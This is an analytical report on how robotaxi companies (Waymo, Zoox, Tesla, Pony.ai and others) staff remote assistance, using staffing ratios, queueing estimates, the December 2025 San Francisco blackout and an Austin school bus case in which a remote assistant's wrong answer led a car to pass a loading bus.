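Waymo cites an audit by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, as evidence that its remote assistance program is sound. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the audit had found the program's policies and practices followed the AVSC's best practice. The auditors examined training and how staff applied it, and spent several days observing operations at a remote assistance facility. They also checked whether the work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. According to Waymo's letter, they looked at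 cybersecurity as well.

The audit gives some independent support to Waymo's description of the job, since auditors who watched assistants for several days would likely have noticed if the assistants were routinely steering cars. It is weaker evidence about whether the system works well. Waymo's accounts of the audit don't include how often cars requested help, how often assistants answered correctly, or whether there were enough assistants. Waymo also mentions a visit to only one facility, which it doesn't name, although the program runs from four centers in two countries.

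A company can follow best practice in training and procedures and still have too few people on duty during an emergency. In December 2025, the month after Waymo announced the audit, a power cut in San Francisco led to more requests than Waymo's assistants could answer promptly.

### Staffing a larger fleet

Waymo's fleet has grown since the letter. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put it at 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Stumpf also writes that Waymo needs teleoperators to remotely steer cars that cause a traffic jam, which contradicts Waymo's own account of the work.

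The figure of 70 assistants dates from February, so dividing October's 4,000 vehicles by it gives a misleading ratio of 57 to one. At February's ratio of about 43 vehicles per assistant, Waymo would need about 93 assistants on duty for 4,000 vehicles and 187 for 8,000. For a fleet of 20,000, it would need to employ at least 1,960 assistants to keep 467 on duty.

Waymo expects to need fewer than that, because it expects requests per mile to keep falling. If the rate of answered requests halved and nothing else changed, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 980 assistants on the payroll. A new count of assistants on duty, published with the fleet's weekly mileage, would show whether each assistant-hour now supports more than 340 miles, but not whether the cars had become better at driving alone or the assistants had become faster or busier.

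## Zoox, Tesla and Chinese fleets: other ways to staff remote help

Waymo staffs its centers to handle the number of requests it expects. Zoox does too, and also reduces the number of cars in service when its remote staff are too busy. Tesla allows remote staff to drive a car as a last resort. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, has told investors that one assistant can cover 20 vehicles. Zoox and Tesla, like Waymo, did not tell Senator Markey how often their cars send requests for help.

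### Zoox's tacticians

Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a passenger could not take over. The company calls its remote assistants TeleGuidance tacticians and employs them in several centers, all in the United States. According to Zoox's March 3, 2026 letter to Markey, a tactician can see and hear what the car does and see its planned next move. The tactician can then assess the scene for the car or suggest a path.

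In 2024, The New York Times described how a technician helps a car that comes to a construction zone it has not seen before, in a passage quoted by NextDraft's *Me and My RC*. A short message appears in a small colored window at the side of the technician's screen, and the technician draws a line with the mouse to send the car a new route around the zone. The line is only a suggestion, so people are not riding in remote control cars, a possibility NextDraft raised. Zoox's *Motion Planning Engineer, TeleGuidance*, a job listing, calls this guidance "human sensor" data, which the planning software combines with other information in real time.

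It is less clear how closely tacticians watch cars that haven't requested help. Zoox wrote to Markey that TeleGuidance "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", but also that tacticians are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. In August 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, gave Zoox permission to demonstrate its cars on public roads for a year. The conditions allowed the cars to run only while a trained remote assistant was on duty, attentive at all times and ready to make each vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over (NHTSA, 2025). An assistant can hardly do that without some way to notice trouble that the car has not reported.

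The published conditions don't limit how many cars one assistant may cover, and Zoox's letter gives no ratio either. NHTSA redacted some limits on remote operations because Zoox claimed confidentiality, and these may include a ratio. A headcount alone would not show how many cars each assistant covers, because some staff time may go to work other than helping robotaxis in service. Zoox advertised for a team lead to supervise tacticians in a department that also runs structured tests and develops new features.

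NHTSA also allowed remote driving for recovering or repositioning a car, which Zoox calls "Rovebot operation." Zoox says its tacticians never drive the cars, so someone else may well do this driving. NHTSA required Zoox to have field staff ready to go to any car, with a means of taking control of it and moving it to safety. They would need some external control, since the car has no steering wheel. Zoox's guide for emergency services (2025) also describes a support team at the scene that works alongside the remote operators.

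The permission required Zoox to report more about remote help than Cruise or Waymo ever made public. Each month, Zoox had to report each car's mileage and list every unplanned input from a person inside or outside a car, even a simple confirmation, with its location and, where applicable, its start and end times. NHTSA could use this data to calculate answered requests per mile and perhaps estimate handling time, but not to determine how many requests the cars resolved before anyone replied. If NHTSA releases these reports, they could be the first detailed public record of how much help a robotaxi fleet receives.

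NHTSA (2026) has since granted Zoox an exemption that allows commercial service from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028. The exemption requires all remote operators to be in the United States, according to Carrier Management (2026). TTD, a federation of transport unions, had urged NHTSA to refuse the exemption. It also wanted the agency to require data on remote interventions and on cars clustering together.

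### Fewer cars when help runs short

When its tacticians have too much work, Zoox can call in more of them, transfer sessions to another center or withdraw cars. It can withdraw cars without a partner's consent because it owns them and handles their routing, remote guidance and customer support itself, according to its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025).

A hypothetical example, using rates that don't come from Zoox, shows how the limit could work. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) put Zoox's demonstration fleet at 105 vehicles. Suppose all 105 are in service, each needs help twice an hour, each answer takes a minute, and Zoox wants its tacticians busy no more than half the time. One tactician can then answer 30 requests an hour, enough for 15 cars.

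| Situation | Tacticians on duty | Answered requests per car per hour | Cars they can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 7 | 2 | 105 |
| Two tacticians absent | 5 | 2 | 75 |
| Requests double | 7 | 4 | 52 |

If two tacticians are absent and Zoox keeps all 105 cars in service, the Erlang C formula gives an average wait of about 15 seconds, and about 38 percent of requests have to wait. Withdrawing 30 cars reduces the average wait to about three seconds. If requests double, the full fleet generates 420 one-minute jobs an hour, which would keep all seven tacticians busy every minute, and the queue would keep growing. Zoox would then have to withdraw about half its cars or find more staff.

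Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reported that Zoox began charging passengers in Las Vegas in August 2026. Withdrawing cars has cost the company more since then, because it loses fares. If each car gives two rides an hour at $15, withdrawing 30 cars costs $900 an hour, while two more tacticians at $30 an hour each would cost $60 an hour. Zoox therefore has good reason to keep spare tacticians on call and to cut the fleet only when it can't get enough of them in time.

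Transferring sessions helps when one center closes for a fire drill or has more work than another, but it doesn't add tacticians. If every center is busy, Zoox has only the other two measures.

Reducing the fleet also takes time, because cars with passengers presumably finish their rides first. If requests suddenly rose to eight per car per hour, the fleet would at first send 14 requests a minute, and seven tacticians could answer only seven. If the cars finished their rides and parked at an even pace over the next 20 minutes, about 35 requests would be waiting after ten minutes, and the last car in line would wait another five minutes. The estimate is rough because a stuck car neither finishes its ride nor sends new requests. Zoox's limit is therefore much better suited to a shortage the company can foresee, such as a thinly staffed night shift, than to a sudden surge in requests.

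NHTSA's 2025 permission also limited Zoox to running 50 cars at once until the company had reported on a full month of operation, supplied certain performance figures and met with the agency. Unlike Zoox's own rule, which ties fleet size to how busy its staff are, this limit tied it to how the cars had performed.

Zoox says its safety case, the argument and evidence that its service is safe enough, adds up the risks from hardware, software and operations. If operations includes remote assistance, having too few tacticians should raise the total risk, which would give Zoox a safety reason to withdraw cars as well as a practical one. But Axios points out that the framework relies on Zoox's own methods and assumptions, and that no independent party has certified it.

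The exemption allows Zoox up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. If all of them were in service and each tactician covered a hypothetical 15 cars, Zoox would need 333 tacticians on duty. At 4.2 employees per position, it would have to employ about 1,400. It would have to hire them all in the United States, whereas Waymo employs about half its assistants in the Philippines.

### Tesla's remote operators

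Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. Its remote operators work there and in Palo Alto, California, where they back up the Austin service. Both cars and riders can send requests for help. Operators monitor the request queue and connect to a car only when software assigns it to them.

The arrangement so far resembles Waymo's, but a connected Tesla operator can do more than give advice. According to Tesla's March 26, 2026 letter to Markey, the operator can change the car's path or destination, lock or unlock its doors, reboot its systems, or "nudge" it a short distance forward or backward at low speed.

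If none of this works, the operator can drive the car at no more than 10 mph. Tesla wrote that operators can take control only at 2 mph or less, but elsewhere in the same letter it wrote that direct input can begin only when the car is stationary. Tesla sensibly argues that remote driving lets a car stuck in a bad position move without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla field worker.

Tesla did not answer Markey's question about network delay. If its connections were as fast as the median for Waymo's American centers, a signal would take about 0.3 seconds to go from the car to the operator and back. A car at 10 mph travels more than 4 feet in that time, and about 15 feet more if the operator takes a second to react. Tesla checks the quality of the connection before it accepts commands, but it did not say how much delay it tolerates or how often operators drive.

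### Why monitors make the remote ratio misleading

Tesla's letter leaves out the safety monitors, employees who ride in its robotaxis. In early 2026 the company paused its rides without monitors, and every robotaxi apparently had one on board after that. Tesla may have changed this since, but counting only remote operators in a ratio for that period would have left out most of the people supervising the cars.

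Suppose a company has 50 robotaxis on the road and two remote operators on duty, or 25 cars per operator. If each car also carries a monitor, 52 people are looking after 50 cars, and the company has saved no driving labor. If it also sends five employees in chase cars, which follow the robotaxis, the total rises to 57, but the remote ratio is still 25 cars per operator.

Monitors can also reduce the number of requests that reach the remote center by moving a stuck car or telling it to continue. In the example, if monitors handle half of all problems, removing them would increase the number of remote operators needed from two to four, assuming the same handling time and occupancy. A ratio measured with monitors on board is therefore a poor guide to how many remote staff the company would need without them.

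### Pony.ai and other Chinese operators

James Peng, Pony.ai's chief executive, said in the company's *First Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that its ratio of vehicles to remote assistants had reached "up to 20," meaning that one assistant could effectively monitor 20 vehicles. Tiancheng Lou, the chief technology officer, said the ratio had been three to one a year earlier.

The "up to 20" figure that Peng presented as an achievement is a maximum. Investors can't tell from it how many assistants were on duty for the fleet on an average day, which Waymo disclosed. Peng also spoke of monitoring 20 vehicles, while Lou said that assistants respond to requests with suggestions and don't control the cars directly. Twenty cars are a lot to watch at once, but answering their requests may be easy if most of them need no help.

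Lou gave some reasons to believe that the workload had fallen. The cars could interpret a traffic officer's gestures without help, and assistants no longer had to check on passengers or inspect the cabin at pickup and drop-off, which could save a lot of work over many rides. But the rise from three to 20 vehicles per assistant in one year might also reflect looser local rules or a change in which staff the company counted. Lou's claim that the ratio was "industry leading" is doubtful, since Cruise had already reported one assistant for every 15 to 20 vehicles in 2023.

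Most of the staff savings come from the early increases in vehicles per assistant. A fleet of 100 cars needs 33 assistants on duty if each covers three vehicles, but only five if each covers 20. Moving from 20 to Waymo's 43 would save fewer than three more assistants. Pony.ai had more than 1,400 robotaxis in March 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). If all of them were in service and each assistant covered 20, the company would need about 70 assistants on duty.

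Pony.ai's Wang Haojun, in remarks carried by the investor site Longport, argued that the remote assistance ratio matters more than the distance between human interventions once a fleet runs without drivers. The ratio is more useful for estimating labor costs. But a company can raise it simply by making its cars wait longer for answers, so if waiting times aren't reported too, a worse service could look like an improvement.

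| Company | Stated ratio | What the ratio counts |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox | None in its letter to Markey | Not applicable |
| Tesla | None in its letter to Markey | Not applicable |
| Pony.ai, early 2024 | 3 vehicles per assistant | Remote assistants; average or maximum not specified |
| Pony.ai, early 2025 | Up to 20 vehicles per assistant | The most vehicles one assistant can monitor, presented as a ratio already achieved |

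The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that two other Chinese robotaxi companies, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide, use remote operators who can drive the cars, while Zoox's approach is closer to Waymo's. Driving a car remotely probably takes longer than answering a question, and the operator can't help another car in the meantime. If every car needs help once an hour and staff are busy half the time, one person can cover 60 cars when each job takes 30 seconds, but only ten when it takes three minutes. So if a company that uses remote driving has fewer cars per remote operator, that doesn't show that its cars need help more often.

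## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections while they waited for remote assistants to reply. Outsiders know more about this shortage of remote help than about most others because Waymo had to explain what happened to a state regulator and city agencies logged much of the evening themselves.

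### The afternoon and evening

Waymo told California's utilities commission that it detected some dark signals as early as noon, and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. City records suggest that some cars did. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) says the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* says the city's 311 line received its first complaint about a Waymo stalled at a dark signal at around 2:30. These are isolated cases, and a car may stop near a fire for reasons unrelated to signals, so Waymo's account could still be right for most of the fleet.

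At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling some cars back because its facilities were losing power. Around 5 p.m., requests to confirm it was safe to cross rose far above their usual level, and answers took longer. At 5:14, an ambulance set out for an address near Natoma and 7th Streets. A disabled Waymo stopped it on the way, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and at 5:46 Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about it, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

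Driverless cars were still on the streets after the suspension. SFMTA, the city's transportation agency, found 42 separate incidents involving them between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. People reported most of the 42 between 6 and 8 p.m. Some reports probably came in late, but Waymo also let riders finish their trips, and a car on its way to a parking space or depot still has to cross intersections where the signals are out.

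Waymo resumed service on Sunday, except in areas that still had no power.

### How many cars stopped

Waymo at first declined to say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), which reported from a commission conference on January 9. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes each time.

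Several later accounts counted each of these stops as a separate car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area. The cars averaged about two stops each, although some may have had none and others several. Waymo also pointed out that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion and other causes unrelated to dark signals.

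After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo counted 62 manual retrievals by its own roadside staff or tow trucks, and two cases of first responders moving a car. SFMTA documented at least four such cases and thinks the true number is higher, because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. Seven of the 42 incidents SFMTA recorded involved Waymo cars blocking city transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

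### How the queue built up

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), which Waymo published three days after the outage, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the cars sometimes sent requests for an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and when many did so at once, the requests arrived faster than assistants could answer them.

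As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 cars reach dark traffic signals at about the same time and each needs one answer. If 70 assistants take 30 seconds per answer, they give 140 answers a minute, so answering every car once takes about seven minutes. A car that gets its answer early drives on, reaches another dark signal perhaps two minutes later and rejoins the queue. If this continues, about 720 of the 1,000 cars will be stopped at any moment.

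On an ordinary evening, the same 1,000 cars might each need two answers an hour, at unrelated times. That is about 33 requests a minute, enough to keep 17 assistants busy. Chance alone would hardly ever push requests past 60 a minute. In a blackout, cars that reach a dark signal every two minutes could send up to 500 requests a minute if they never had to wait. An average such as Waymo's 43 vehicles per assistant reflects ordinary evenings, so it is of very little use for judging staffing in a blackout.

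Adding assistants doesn't solve this if the fleet grows at the same rate. A larger pool evens out random variation in requests, but with 2,000 cars and 140 assistants, answering one request from every car would still take seven minutes. Myrna Melgar, who chaired a city hearing on the outage in March 2026, told KQED that Waymo's support infrastructure was adequate for day-to-day operations but not for a disaster.

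The illustration probably overstates the number of requests on December 20. At 140 answers a minute, 70 assistants could have given 7,700 answers in the 55 minutes before the suspension. Waymo reported that its cars crossed "more than 7,000" dark signals that day. If the total was only slightly above 7,000, the assistants could have answered one request for every signal with time to spare. Unless cars sent several requests per signal, the real capacity must have been much lower. The figure of 70 dates from February 2026, and those assistants serve every city. Some may not have been certified for this kind of question, and judging a crowded intersection at night may take longer than 30 seconds.

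Poor handling of the queue is another possible explanation. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith speculated that weak systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of assistants alone. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car's request before those of the cars ahead would not get it moving.

Lost connections may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks, and some cars may have been unable to reach remote staff. In its filing, Waymo attributed the problem to the volume of requests and didn't mention lost connections. Late answers seem the more likely main cause because most stopped cars eventually drove on, although cars could also have done so once a lost connection was restored.

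Waymo said the surge in requests also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city therefore had trouble reporting which cars were blocking emergency vehicles when Waymo most needed to know. A similar failure occurred in June 2025, when the mayor had to text Waymo after dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

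Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had delayed because it wanted riders to reach their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had proved too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Those are reasonable grounds for not stopping at the first dark signal, but they are less convincing after 5 p.m., when Waymo's request data showed that the assistants were falling behind.

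### What Waymo changed

By the end of January, Waymo had given staff a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the reason for dark signals and is meant to reduce requests for confirmation. It had also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Waymo said it had set its confirmation rules "out of an abundance of caution" early on, when its fleet was smaller.

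At the hearing, Waymo also described more training for hotline staff, a triage system for operational problems and better staffing during major incidents. It would not say how many people it had added. The city's fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" notices directly, but the company's representative did not commit to that.

There is little public evidence that the changes work. Waymo's filing describes the new features but gives no results. The most useful test would compare the share of dark-signal crossings that led to a request before and after the update, but Waymo has published neither figure. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission approved an updated passenger safety plan, but Waymo had submitted it in connection with a larger service area and a new vehicle, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice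 Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The approval therefore doesn't show whether the fleet would cope better with another blackout.

### The gridlock of July 4, 2026

Six months after the outage, Waymo cars were again blocking streets in San Francisco, this time around a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge that drew more than 100,000 people. Waymo had sent an employee to the city's emergency operations center and agreed to limit where riders could hail cars, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Even so, the center received reports of stalled cars more than two hours before the 9:30 p.m. show.

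Several cars ran out of battery in the traffic. Tow trucks could not reach them, and the street stayed blocked for two hours. More than 30 Waymos also got stuck in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

The city would have had traffic jams even without robotaxis. Streetsblog San Francisco's *Lack of good transit is the real culprit* (2026) points out that this part of the waterfront has no rail service and very few high-capacity buses, and that transit trips took two to three times as long as usual. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" but conceded its cars had contributed to it.

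No public evidence shows that a shortage of remote assistants caused the July gridlock. Waymo has not mentioned a surge of requests in its published statements, and advice from a remote assistant can't move a car with a flat battery. Assistants could have helped earlier in the evening, before the batteries ran down, if they had been able to guide cars out of the area. It is unknown whether any car sent a request for such help.

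One incident seems more like something an assistant could have resolved. At Lake and Arguello Streets, a line of Waymos sat behind a disabled one instead of driving around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers gradually realized the cars weren't moving and overtook them one by one, so there was apparently room to pass. The waiting cars may have classified the disabled one as ordinary traffic and never requested help. Or they may have requested help and received no response, or one they couldn't use. Waymo's request logs for that street would show which happened.

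### More assistants or fewer requests

Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that after the December outage Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for rules to ensure backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. Waymo relied mainly on reducing requests for help, but said it had also improved staffing. The table compares these two remedies for the invented fleet of 1,000 cars. It shows the average minutes from one dark signal to the next, including two minutes of driving but leaving out small random delays.

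| Assistants free to answer | Cars ask at every dark signal | At every second signal | At every fourth signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 14.3 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| 70 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 140 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

While the assistants are overloaded, halving the number of requests speeds up the cars as much as doubling the number of assistants does. Once there is no queue, neither measure helps much.

Keeping a reserve of 70 more assistants on duty around the clock would cost about $353,000 a week at the illustrative wage of $30 an hour used for Cruise, or about 70 cents for each of the roughly 500,000 weekly trips that The Star reports. Waymo could pay less by keeping people on call, but they would have to log in within minutes, because less than an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Waymo might also train customer service staff to answer only the question about dark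 signals, which is much narrower than an assistant's full job.

The main risk of relying on a reserve of remote assistants is that the connection may fail too, and then no number of assistants could help. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, which could take down the cellular network along with the power. The reserve would also have to grow with the fleet, and most of its members would have little to do on a normal day.

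Cars that request help less often can keep moving without a connection, but they may also cross intersections when they shouldn't. Marking a blackout region gives the cars better information, which is safer than simply setting them to proceed with less certainty, but the marking has to be accurate. If power returns to one signal while the region is still marked, a car that fails to detect the light would be less likely to request help before treating the intersection as a four-way stop, even if cross traffic has a green light.

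Koopman's concern that confused cars may not request help applies here too. On July 4, one Waymo carried two passengers over a lit firework and kept going until it stalled at another intersection. In May, another drove through a closed highway lane past construction workers. Neither case involved a dark signal, but both suggest that a car's confidence is a poor guide to whether it needs help.

The most useful missing figure is how often assistants told a car at a dark signal not to go. If they almost never did so in the thousands of crossings on December 20, the confirmations added delay and very little safety, and Waymo was right to cut them. But if assistants refused even one in 200 requests, cutting the confirmations could lead to dozens of bad crossings in an outage of the same size. Waymo presumably has this figure, since it logs every interaction.

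Reducing requests seems the better remedy for power cuts, provided that assistants rarely said no. A blackout mark won't help with an unforeseen surge, though, so Waymo still needs some people in reserve and must be ready to stop service early. Where the cars wait also matters. Smith wants SAE to set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. He argues that a system may not qualify as level 4, the level at which a car handles such situations without a driver, if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. A car that pulled over before requesting help could wait several minutes and do far less harm, although it may have nowhere to pull over on a gridlocked street.

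## The school bus case: when the assistant's answer is wrong

In the December power cut, the main problem was late answers from remote assistants. About three weeks later, in Austin, Texas, an assistant gave a Waymo car a wrong answer, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up students. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining the case (HWY26FH007).

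### What happened in Austin

The details come from NTSB's preliminary notice of March 3, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended both stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side. The street has no divider, and traffic in both directions should have stopped. It was daylight and clear.

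An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle went by, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No." The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

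The Waymo did better than the drivers around it until the remote assistant answered. It would have obeyed the law if it had stayed where it was until the bus folded its stop arms. We don't know what it would have done without an answer, but the one it got seems to have made its driving worse.

The NTSB has not explained why the assistant said no. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, asks whether the assistant held an American driver's license and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The assistant worked in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff with foreign licenses probably had nothing to do with it. An ordinary network delay of 150 milliseconds is also an unlikely cause, because the bus was stopped long enough for four vehicles to pass. The assistant could have been looking at a frozen picture, or a passing car could have hidden the stop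 arms. The assistant could also have seen several drivers go by and assumed the bus wasn't loading.

The wording of the question may also have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so "No" could answer either. If Waymo asked them separately, its software could identify when an assistant's answer contradicted something the car had clearly detected.

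A trade press headline, School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), went further than the investigators had. NTSB has established that the assistant's answer was wrong and that the car then passed the bus, but it is still investigating the probable cause, which could include the screen the assistant used, the question the assistant was asked or the way the software treats a reply.

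Since March, NTSB has expanded its investigation to include another illegal pass in Austin, on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). When the investigation opened in January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* estimated that it would take 12 to 14 months. Koopman expected 12 to 24 months in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, so the final report may not appear until early 2028.

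### A recall for a different fault

Waymo cars had been passing school buses in Austin and Atlanta for months before January 12. By the end of January, the Austin school district had documented 23 cases and Atlanta's schools nine (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Waymo traced some of them to a software fault unrelated to remote assistants.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the fault. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. When a car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, this software could classify the car as being in the bus's way. The car would then drive on to clear the road while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop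 arm out.

Waymo linked 12 citations to this behavior, all from September 25 to November 14. It corrected the software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall in December. The correction stops a car from putting the bus's progress ahead of the duty to wait, but it can't prevent an assistant from answering "No" to a question about the bus's signals. The January 12 case came eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the correction.

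The recalled software may not explain every other violation, though. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether the correction had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said that most of the incidents had happened after November 2025 and that it would look for their causes. Some could have resulted from further software faults and others from assistants' wrong answers.

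NHTSA had asked about remote assistance before the January case. In a December 3 letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked what part remote assistance played at stopped school buses and what criteria the software or an assistant uses to decide that a car may proceed. It also requested video of any remote involvement in the incidents. The replies should allow NHTSA to sort the violations by cause.

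*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but citations undercount violations. The first known case of the recalled fault, on September 22, 2025, led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. The period since March also includes the summer vacation, when fewer school buses run.

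### Can a car reject a wrong answer?

All seven companies that replied to Markey gave some assurance that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that even if a tactician saw outdated images, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk." Motional wrote that an object in the planned path, for example, would keep its car from proceeding whatever the assistant suggested. Waymo was more careful, writing that its system "can" reject suggestions and that it designed the system to refuse unsafe *path* suggestions.

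A car can check a path suggested by a remote assistant against its sensors, but when it sends a question because its own reading is uncertain, it has little to check the answer against.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong answer one time in 100, whether the bus's signals are on or off. The car first estimates the chance that the signals are on, then receives a "No" from the assistant. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the signals are on despite that answer. The last column assumes that a second assistant also says "No" and makes mistakes independently of the first.

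| Car's estimate before asking | After one "No" | After two independent "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 50% | 1% |

A car that was 99 percent sure the bus was loading should stay put after a single "No" from the assistant, because the chance that the bus is loading is still one in two. A car that was only 50 percent sure has much less reason to doubt the assistant. The assurance that a car can catch an assistant's mistake is therefore more credible when the car was already nearly sure than when it needed help.

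Whether a remaining risk of 1 percent is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to pass a loading bus than to wait needlessly. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the car should go only when the chance that the bus is loading is below about 0.1 percent. A single "No" doesn't bring the chance that low in any row of the table. Waymo could therefore accept a single answer when it keeps a car waiting but require more evidence before a car passes a school bus. It could ask a second assistant or have the car look again after a few seconds. Two assistants who watch the same obstructed video may make the same mistake, however, so the second look should come from another camera or a later moment.

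The Austin case shows that the check can fail, since the car accepted a wrong answer. We don't know how uncertain the car was, because Waymo's cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed without help, and NTSB hasn't published how the car's software interpreted the bus. If the software recognized the flashing lights with high confidence and the car still followed the assistant's "No," the fault would lie in how Waymo combines the software's interpretation with the assistant's answer, and would be easier to fix.

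Waymo's collision avoidance was presumably still working as the car drove past the bus. Waymo said in its recall filing that the sensors that detect pedestrians remained fully functional during the earlier violations. But a car that detects every visible pedestrian can still be dangerous beside a loading school bus, because a child may come out from behind the bus too late for anyone to brake. That is why the law makes drivers stop. On January 23, a child in Santa Monica, California, ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said its car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, but it still hit her, causing minor injuries.

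### Other cases, and how they became public

An incident in San Francisco in January 2024 looks like an earlier example. According to Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, one of its cars stopped at an intersection, then started forward while the light was red. A moped rider lost control, fell and slid in front of the car, but neither the rider nor the moped touched it. Press accounts attributed the car's movement to a mistake by a remote assistant. If they are right, this case casts more doubt on the companies' assurance than the Austin case does, because a red light is usually much easier for software to read than a school bus.

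Two other well-known crashes did not result from a remote assistant's wrong answer. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 moved off without waiting for advice. In Santa Monica, NTSB found that a remote assistant, also in Novi, called 911 and directed the car to the curb, but only after the collision.

Markey asked the companies for every crash, disengagement or near-miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had had no such crashes or near-misses. Interiano repeated that Aurora's assistants only give advice, which doesn't answer the question. Waymo and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, called the information confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question in its letter. Zoox pointed to its crash reports to NHTSA, which it said would include any role its tacticians played.

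Crash reports would miss a case like the one in Austin because there was no collision. The case became public because Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm, and the district reports violations to the police. The bus video could show only that the car stopped and then drove on. Investigators could establish that a person had said "No" only because they had access to the exchange between the car and the assistant.

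Few other mistakes by assistants leave this kind of evidence. If an assistant wrongly tells a car that a lane is open, the car may drive into roadworks and back out without any camera there recording it. The known cases are therefore probably a small part of the total, but we can't say how small. None of the seven companies gave Markey a rate of wrong answers, though several described systems for measuring their assistants' performance.

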